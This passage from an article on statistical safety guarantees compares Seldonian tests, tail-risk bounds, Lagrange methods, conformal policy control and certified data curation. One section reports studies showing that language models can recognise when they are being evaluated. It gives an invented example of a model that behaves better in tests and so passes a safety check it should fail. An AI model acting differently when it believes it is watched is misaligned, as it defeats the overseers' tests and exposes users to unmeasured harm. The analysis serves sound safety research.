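The bound is below the limit, so the policy passes. A single harm would raise the average to 1 percent and make the policy fail. The test therefore accepts this unsafe policy 37 percent of the time, although $\delta$ is 5 percent. Doubling the margin in candidate selection does not help, because the margin is zero.

More data help, but slowly if the harm rate is only just above the limit:

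| Cases in the safety test | Unsafe policy passes, harm rate 1% | Unsafe policy passes, harm rate just above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% |
| 600 | 2% | 20% |
| 6,000 | Under 0.1% | 8% |

The t bound is usually justified by the fact that averages are nearly normal in large samples. For a rare harm, how large the sample must be depends on the expected number of harmful cases. With 6,000 cases and a harm rate of 0.5 percent, the expected number is 30, and the bound's error rate is still above 5 percent. If a harm occurs in 1 out of 4,000 answers, a test with 4,000 prompts has about a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it.

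For harms that either occur or do not, the exact binomial bound solves this problem. After 100 harmless cases, it gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the rate of harm, so the policy fails. Certifying a rate of at most 0.5 percent takes 598 harmless cases. The bound requires equally weighted cases, so it does not apply directly to histories with varying importance weights.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

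Harms also differ in severity, and an average can hide a few terrible outcomes. Suppose treatment A has a cost of 1 every day, while treatment B costs nothing on 99 days and 100 on the hundredth. Both average 1. A user who wants to prevent the hundredth day can put a limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes:

| Measure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
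|---|---|---|
| Average over all days | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 5 percent | 1 | 20 |
| Average over the worst 1 percent | 1 | 100 |

Some risk-sensitive methods put CVaR into the objective. Thomas and colleagues object that these methods do not let users choose from a broad range of definitions of harm and typically provide no practical guarantee. A Seldonian algorithm could instead constrain CVaR, with $g$ equal to the CVaR of the costs minus the user's limit.

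CVaR is harder to test than an average of separate scores, because whether a day belongs to the worst 5 percent depends on all the other days. Chandak and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a confidence band for the whole distribution of returns. The algorithm finds the most pessimistic distribution that fits inside the band and calculates its CVaR.

For example, suppose 1,000 days are recorded under the candidate policy, with returns between 0 and 1, and each of the worst 100 days scores 0.4. A standard 95 percent band allows the true share of days below any given return to be 3.9 percentage points higher than the observed share. In the most pessimistic case, therefore, 3.9 percent of days score 0, and the rest of the worst tenth, 6.1 percent of days, score 0.4. The lower bound on the average return of the worst tenth is about 0.25.

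Raising that bound to 0.38, which is 0.02 below the observed value, would take about 60,000 days. Hoeffding's bound on the overall average reaches the same margin with about 3,700 days.

A small change in conditions can make a tail bound useless. Chandak and colleagues account for such changes by widening the band by $\epsilon$, the largest shift the user expects in the share of returns below any value. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the widened band allows 1 percent of days to have the lowest possible return, so it provides no useful limit on the worst 1 percent, however many old records there are.

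A simpler constraint limits how often an outcome crosses a threshold, for example by allowing a cost above 50 on at most 1 percent of days. Each day either crosses the threshold or does not, so the exact binomial bound applies. But this constraint treats a cost of 51 the same as a cost of 5,000.

Another approach is to assume a shape for the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits CVaR during training. When costs are too high, the CVaR limit raises the penalty on them faster than a limit on the mean would. One of the paper's theorems assumes that extreme costs follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for rare, large values. Under that assumption, if the worst 1 percent of costs average exactly the limit, the probability that a cost exceeds the limit is about 0.37 percent for an exponential tail and 0.25 percent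 for one heavier tail.

The theorem assumes that the true CVaR is within the limit, which a safety test would have to establish. The assumed shape is also hard to check, because extreme costs have the fewest data. A guarantee that depended on that shape would be quasi-Seldonian at best.

### Whether writing the constraint is the hard part

Users need less data if they constrain a more common event that tends to precede the rare one. If near misses with a robot are 100 times as common as injuries, a user could limit near misses to 1 shift in 100 instead of injuries to 1 in 10,000. The test would then need about 300 shifts without a near miss instead of 30,000 without an injury. This protects people only if the ratio stays the same under the new controller. A controller might reduce near misses where the sensors can detect them and still injure as many people elsewhere.

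Choices like this support the objection that writing the right constraint is harder than the statistics. Thomas and colleagues say that their discrimination measure for résumés is illustrative and does not capture every kind of discrimination. In the grade experiments they used the machine learning community's definition of disparate impact, and they warn that it may not match the legal one, so a classifier could pass the safety test and still break the law.

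A constraint can also leave out some harms. A Seldonian algorithm still maximises an objective, so it will choose a policy that causes those harms if doing so raises the score. In the insulin experiment, for example, the policies it chose often led to more time with high blood sugar.

Thomas and colleagues reply that their framework makes it possible to enforce a stated constraint and leaves the choice of constraint to experts in the application. For example, doctors might accept a "slight" increase in "mildly" low blood sugar in exchange for a "significant" reduction in high blood sugar, but they would still have to put numbers on all three words.

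Prinster and colleagues, who are not part of the group that founded the field, support part of this reply. They also object to algorithms that make users find a penalty weight by trial and error when the users already know the risk limit they want.

The reply is convincing for harms that experts can define and software can score, such as a gap in false negative rates, but it does little for harms that nobody has yet put into measurable terms. A constraint requires less of the user than a complete objective, because it only has to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. But people may trust a solution because it passed the test, even when the constraint was wrong.

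Prinster and colleagues object that Seldonian algorithms cannot regulate a solution that a third party has already built. A hospital that buys a finished dosing program, for example, cannot repeat the search that produced it. The hospital could still run a safety test on the program, since the test works on any fixed candidate. But if the program failed, the hospital would get No Solution Found instead of a more cautious version.

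### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike an insulin policy with two settings, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can pick up signs of a test from the text it receives. In *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark of this ability, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions. Of the 746 records, 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models answered several questions about whether each record came from a test, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

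The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a random test record gets a higher score than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models' accuracy ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each commercial family did best. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.95 for records of agents carrying out tasks.

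*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of six models, with an accuracy above 0.7 on the same scale. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

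A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise tests, and they asked the models directly, which may have prompted the models to look for signs they would otherwise have ignored. But they also cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with this awareness, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed.

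If a model does behave better in tests, it breaks the assumption that the scores in the safety test average out to the harm in actual use. In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 2 percent of the requests it takes to be real and 0.1 percent of those it takes to be tests. It classifies 80 percent of each kind correctly:

| Setting | Calculation | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test | 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% | 0.48% |
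| Actual use | 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 2% | 1.62% |

With a limit of 1 percent and 4,000 test prompts, this model would pass a t test about 99 percent of the time. More prompts would raise that probability, because they tighten the bound around the wrong value.

The underlying problem is that the test prompts differ from the real ones. If developers drew the test prompts at random from real requests and presented them in exactly the same way, the model could not tell them apart, and the guarantee would hold even for a model that would behave differently if it recognized a test. This is feasible for single questions, provided that future requests resemble past ones. It is harder for agents, because developers cannot let an untested agent delete real files or send real payments. They have to simulate the environment, and any flaw in the simulation could help the agent recognize the test.

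Long conversations present a similar difficulty. Developers can take a real conversation, remove the last few messages and let the new model continue from there, but the earlier messages still come from another model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, and the family of models that had written the original conversation still affected how much it looked like a test.

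## Other ways to guarantee a constraint

A Seldonian algorithm limits how often it returns an unacceptable solution. It assumes that future cases resemble the data, and it returns No Solution Found when it has too little data. Other methods provide different guarantees, such as safety during learning or a limit on average harm. They also differ in their assumptions and in what they do when they have too little data.

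### Lagrange multipliers

Constrained reinforcement learning usually turns the constraint into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, during training. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach for problems such as robot navigation. Their robot must stay within a safe set of states for a whole run with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is a chance constraint, so $\varepsilon$ limits the rate of harm, unlike the Seldonian $\delta$. Training looks for the policy $\theta$ that maximises

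$$f(\theta) + \lambda\big(\Pr(\text{safe run} \mid \theta) - (1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

The algorithm updates the multiplier $\lambda$ after each run:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(u_k - \varepsilon)\}$$

Here $u_k$ is 1 if run $k$ left the safe set and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, an unsafe run raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a safe run lowers it by 0.005, so one unsafe run in 20 leaves $\lambda$ where it was. If unsafe runs are more common than that, $\lambda$ keeps rising and training gives more weight to safety. Safe RLHF adjusts its penalty in a similar way.

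Chen and colleagues prove that, as training continues indefinitely, the probability of a safe run, averaged over all the policies produced during training, is at least $1-\varepsilon$. But a user deploys only one of those policies, and it may be less safe than the average. If training alternated between policies that are unsafe in 0 and 10 percent of runs, the average would meet a 5 percent limit even though half the policies exceeded it. The proof also assumes that each step finds a nearly optimal policy for the current $\lambda$, whereas the version used in the experiments makes only one small update per step.

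The theorem does not give a number of runs after which the constraint holds, so it guarantees little about a single finite data set. With fixed records, the multiplier can respond only to harm they contain. Suppose the user allows hypoglycaemia on 2 percent of days and a policy causes it on 5 percent. A sample of 40 days would contain no episode 13 percent of the time. In that case $\lambda$ would fall to zero and the algorithm would still return a policy.

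Most constrained reinforcement learning limits the average total cost of a run instead. Chen and colleagues point out that such a limit can allow a violation in every run if the violations are small enough. A user who wants whole runs to be safe can compensate with a stricter limit. For example, if each run has 100 steps and at most 0.05 percent of steps are unsafe on average, then at most 5 percent of runs contain an unsafe step. This limit is stricter than necessary because it counts a run with ten unsafe steps ten times.

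### Gaussian processes and safe trials

Learning from trials can cause harm before there is a finished policy to test. The random settings in the insulin experiment, for example, could harm a real patient. Safe optimization with *Gaussian processes* aims to make every trial safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used it in 2016 to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. The algorithm works as follows:

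1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Use the results so far to compute an estimate and a confidence interval for every other setting. The intervals are narrow near settings already tried and wide elsewhere.
3. Treat a setting as safe only if its whole interval lies within the safety limit.
4. Try one of the safe settings, either because it looks good or because its result could show that more settings are safe. Then return to step 2.

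With high probability, every setting the algorithm tries is safe, provided that the true function is as smooth as the model assumes.

The role of this assumption is easier to see with a simpler kind of smoothness. Suppose a patient accepts hypoglycaemia on at most 5 percent of days, and past data put the rate at no more than 3 percent when the dose setting $CR$ is 10.5. If changing $CR$ by 1 can change the rate by at most 4 percentage points, every value from 10 to 11 is safe to try. But if the rate can actually change twice as fast, a $CR$ of 10 could cause hypoglycaemia on 7 percent of days, and the patient would find this out only by trying it.

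A Seldonian safety test needs no such assumption, because it uses evidence about the candidate itself. But it protects only against bad results of the search and does not make data collection safe. When data are scarce, the Gaussian process method stays close to its starting point, and it may never reach a better setting if unsafe ones lie in between.

### Conformal Policy Control

Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues presented in 2026, requires smoothness of the policy, which its designer can control, and not of the world. The method starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose average loss is at most the user's limit $\alpha$, and an optimised policy $\pi_1$ that nobody has tested. The loss might be 1 when an action causes harm and 0 otherwise. Like SPIBB, the method limits how far the new policy departs from the old one, in this case by capping its action probabilities:

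$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \min\{\pi_1(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\}$$

The method caps each action's probability at $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In this invented example, actions A, B and C cause harm 0, 5 and 30 percent of the time:

| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
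| 1/6 (safe policy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 14% |
| 7 (optimised policy) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 22% |

If the limit were 10 percent and the user knew these rates, the best choice would be $\beta = 1$. In practice the rates are unknown, so the method estimates the loss by applying importance sampling to the safe policy's records. It raises $\beta$ in steps for as long as

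$$B\,w_{\max} + \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i \le \alpha$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss in record $i$, $w_i$ is that record's importance weight, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight the next case could have. All the weights, including $w_{\max}$, add up to 1. The first term treats the next case as if it will turn out as badly as possible. The search stops at the first $\beta$ that fails and uses the one before it.

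The software can sample from the chosen policy by drawing an action from $\pi_0$ and accepting it with probability $\min\{1, \pi_1/(\beta\pi_0)\}$, drawing again after each rejection. This works even for a language model with too many possible answers to list. A user can change $\alpha$ without retraining either policy.

The theorem limits the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon_s$$

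The term $\epsilon_s$ measures the relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one record is replaced by another. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon_s = 0.02$, the limit is 0.118. The theorem requires the policy to change smoothly with $\beta$, which the capping rule ensures. It also requires exact weights, but these take too long to compute after several rounds of updates, so the software approximates them.

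### Average loss and high probability

The expectation in this theorem averages over data sets as well as future cases. Neither this guarantee nor a Seldonian one implies the other, as two invented algorithms show. Both have a limit of 10 percent on harm:

- The first returns a policy that harms 2 percent of people on nine-tenths of data sets and 82 percent on the rest. The average is 10 percent, so the limit on expected loss holds. But the policy breaks the limit on 10 percent of data sets, twice as often as a Seldonian constraint with $\delta = 0.05$ allows.
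- The second returns a policy that harms 10 percent of people on 95 percent of data sets and everyone on the rest. The Seldonian constraint holds, but the average is 14.5 percent.

A strict enough limit on expected loss implies the Seldonian constraint. If the policy harms at most 0.5 percent of people on average across data sets, it can harm more than 10 percent of people on at most 5 percent of data sets. That limit is 20 times as strict as the original limit of 10 percent.

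Limiting the average takes less data. If the records in the example with actions A, B and C matched the true harm rates exactly, the conformal rule would accept $\beta = 0.5$ with about 60 records, whereas a t bound with $\delta = 0.05$ would need about 520. Prinster and colleagues consider an average appropriate for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular case.

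The conformal method also adjusts more gradually when data is scarce. With fewer records, $w_{\max}$ is larger and the search stops at a smaller $\beta$, so the user gets a policy closer to the safe one. This works only if the safe policy's loss is within the limit. Like the Seldonian guarantee, the method assumes that future situations come from the same distribution as past ones.

### Experiments with Conformal Policy Control

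Prinster and colleagues compared a high-probability guarantee with a limit on expected loss. They split medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among the rest. Their method for choosing the confidence threshold, a relative of Conformal Policy Control that limits expected loss, met every target. Learn Then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee, was more cautious and kept fewer of the true claims.

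The other experiments used Conformal Policy Control itself. In one, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, and at most 20 percent of its choices were allowed to break an artificial constraint. The method kept violations within the limit, and the program's predictions were sometimes more accurate than they were without it.

In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. Conformal Policy Control kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit. With limits above 60 percent, it also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

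The last experiment compared constrained Bayesian optimization with and without Conformal Policy Control, using a Gaussian process to model the objective and a classifier to model the constraint. Without Conformal Policy Control, the optimizer exceeded the 40 percent limit on violations at all three settings of its randomness. With it, the optimizer stayed well below the limit and scored about as well or better. The experiment did not test Conformal Policy Control against the approach of Berkenkamp and colleagues, because the baseline had no safety guarantee.

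A violation in these three experiments wastes a trial but injures nobody, so limits of 20 to 60 percent are reasonable. The experiments provide little evidence about limits of 1 percent or less, where the term for the next case would require far more records.

### Can a Seldonian algorithm regulate someone else's model?

The conformal method can make an unsafe model safe enough to deploy by capping its probabilities. Prinster and colleagues consider this the biggest difference from Seldonian algorithms, which they say cannot regulate a model that someone else trained.

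The usual Seldonian design could only accept or reject such a model, but the definition also allows a designer to cap the model at several values of $\beta$ and run the safety test on the resulting policies. In 2015, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* similarly mixed its candidate with the baseline.

With *fixed-sequence testing*, the designer would not have to divide $\delta$ among the tests. The algorithm would fix the list of $\beta$ values in advance, test them in increasing order, each at the full $\delta$, and stop at the first failure. It could return an unsafe policy only if the first unsafe policy on the list passed its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

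Such an algorithm would regulate a third party's model with a high-probability guarantee, but it would need more data than the conformal method. Both approaches would need the model's action probabilities, which a vendor might not disclose.

### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use fixed-sequence testing to certify a training set before any policy exists. Their method is for users who cannot write down a cost for every action but can judge which of two short clips looks safer. It works as follows:

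1. Train a program on pairs of clips, and use it to score every recorded history for safety.
2. Draw 200 histories at random, and label each one according to whether its total cost exceeded a budget.
3. Test whether at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest-scoring 15 percent of histories are unsafe. If the test passes, try progressively larger selections until one fails.
4. Train a policy to imitate the last selection that passed.

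The probability of certifying a selection in which more than a fraction $\alpha$ of histories are unsafe is at most $\delta$. This guarantee has the form of a Seldonian constraint, where the solution is a data set and $g$ is its unsafe fraction minus $\alpha$. The test is exact because it counts unsafe histories in a random sample from a finite collection. About 30 of the 200 labelled histories fall in the first selection. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the selection passes if at most four of them are unsafe.

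If the first selection fails, the method makes a cautious selection, reports it as uncertified, and still uses it to train a policy. A user who wanted Seldonian protection would have to treat that report as No Solution Found.

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 simulated robot tasks, using the simulator's own costs in place of human judgements. The policies' average cost was within budget on 12 tasks. Imitating only histories known to be safe also succeeded on 12, but required a label for every history. Three offline reinforcement learning methods that used the cost of every action succeeded on five, four and two tasks when given the same budgets. Haroon and Fleming's method certified a selection at $\alpha = 0.25$ on only four tasks.

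The experiments also show that a guarantee over all runs can hold even when the certificates issued are unreliable. On the navigation task PointGoal2, Haroon and Fleming simulated the labelling 6,000 times. The method issued 283 certificates, all of them wrong, but the guarantee held because this was less than 5 percent of the runs. On PointGoal1, the method issued a certificate in 65 percent of runs, and only 7 percent of those certificates were wrong.

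### Safe data and an unsafe policy

The certificate applies to the selected histories and does not guarantee that a policy trained on them will stay within budget. On a task called Swimmer, the method usually could not certify a selection at $\alpha = 0.25$. Only 14.5 percent of the selection it fell back on was unsafe, well within the target, yet the resulting policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. At the looser level of $\alpha = 0.40$, the method did certify a selection, but the policy's cost was still 24. Even a policy that imitated only histories known to be within budget had a cost of 37.

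An imitation policy makes small mistakes, which can lead it into situations the training data do not cover. Haroon and Fleming give an upper bound on the resulting extra cost, but it is too loose to be useful. Over 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, an average imitation error of 0.1 percent gives a bound of 2,000, twice the largest possible total cost.

They therefore also tested the finished policies, much as a Seldonian safety test would. They ran each policy 2,000 more times in the simulator and computed an upper confidence bound on its average cost. On 10 of the 15 tasks, the bound was within budget for all five trained policies. On a task called PointCircle1, with a budget of 25, three of the five policies had average costs between 5 and 7, while the other two averaged 28 and 59. Properties of the training data poorly predicted which policies would fail. Only testing the policies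 themselves could reliably identify the bad ones, and outside a simulator, that would require deploying a policy before it was known to be safe.

The table compares the guarantees:

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | When data are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithm | An unacceptable solution on at most a fraction $\delta$ of data sets | Future cases resemble the data, and the confidence bound is valid | Returns No Solution Found |
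| Lagrange multipliers, as in Chen and colleagues | Enough safe runs on average over all the policies in training, in the limit | Nearly optimal policy at every step, endless training | Returns a policy anyway |
| Gaussian-process safe optimization | Every trial is safe, with high probability | A safe starting point and a smooth enough function | Stays near the starting point |
| Conformal Policy Control | Expected loss of at most $\alpha$ plus a stability term | A safe policy, known action probabilities and stable conditions | Moves closer to the safe policy |
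| Certified Safety Curation | A wrongly certified training set with probability at most $\delta$ | A random sample of histories with correct labels | Trains on an uncertified selection |
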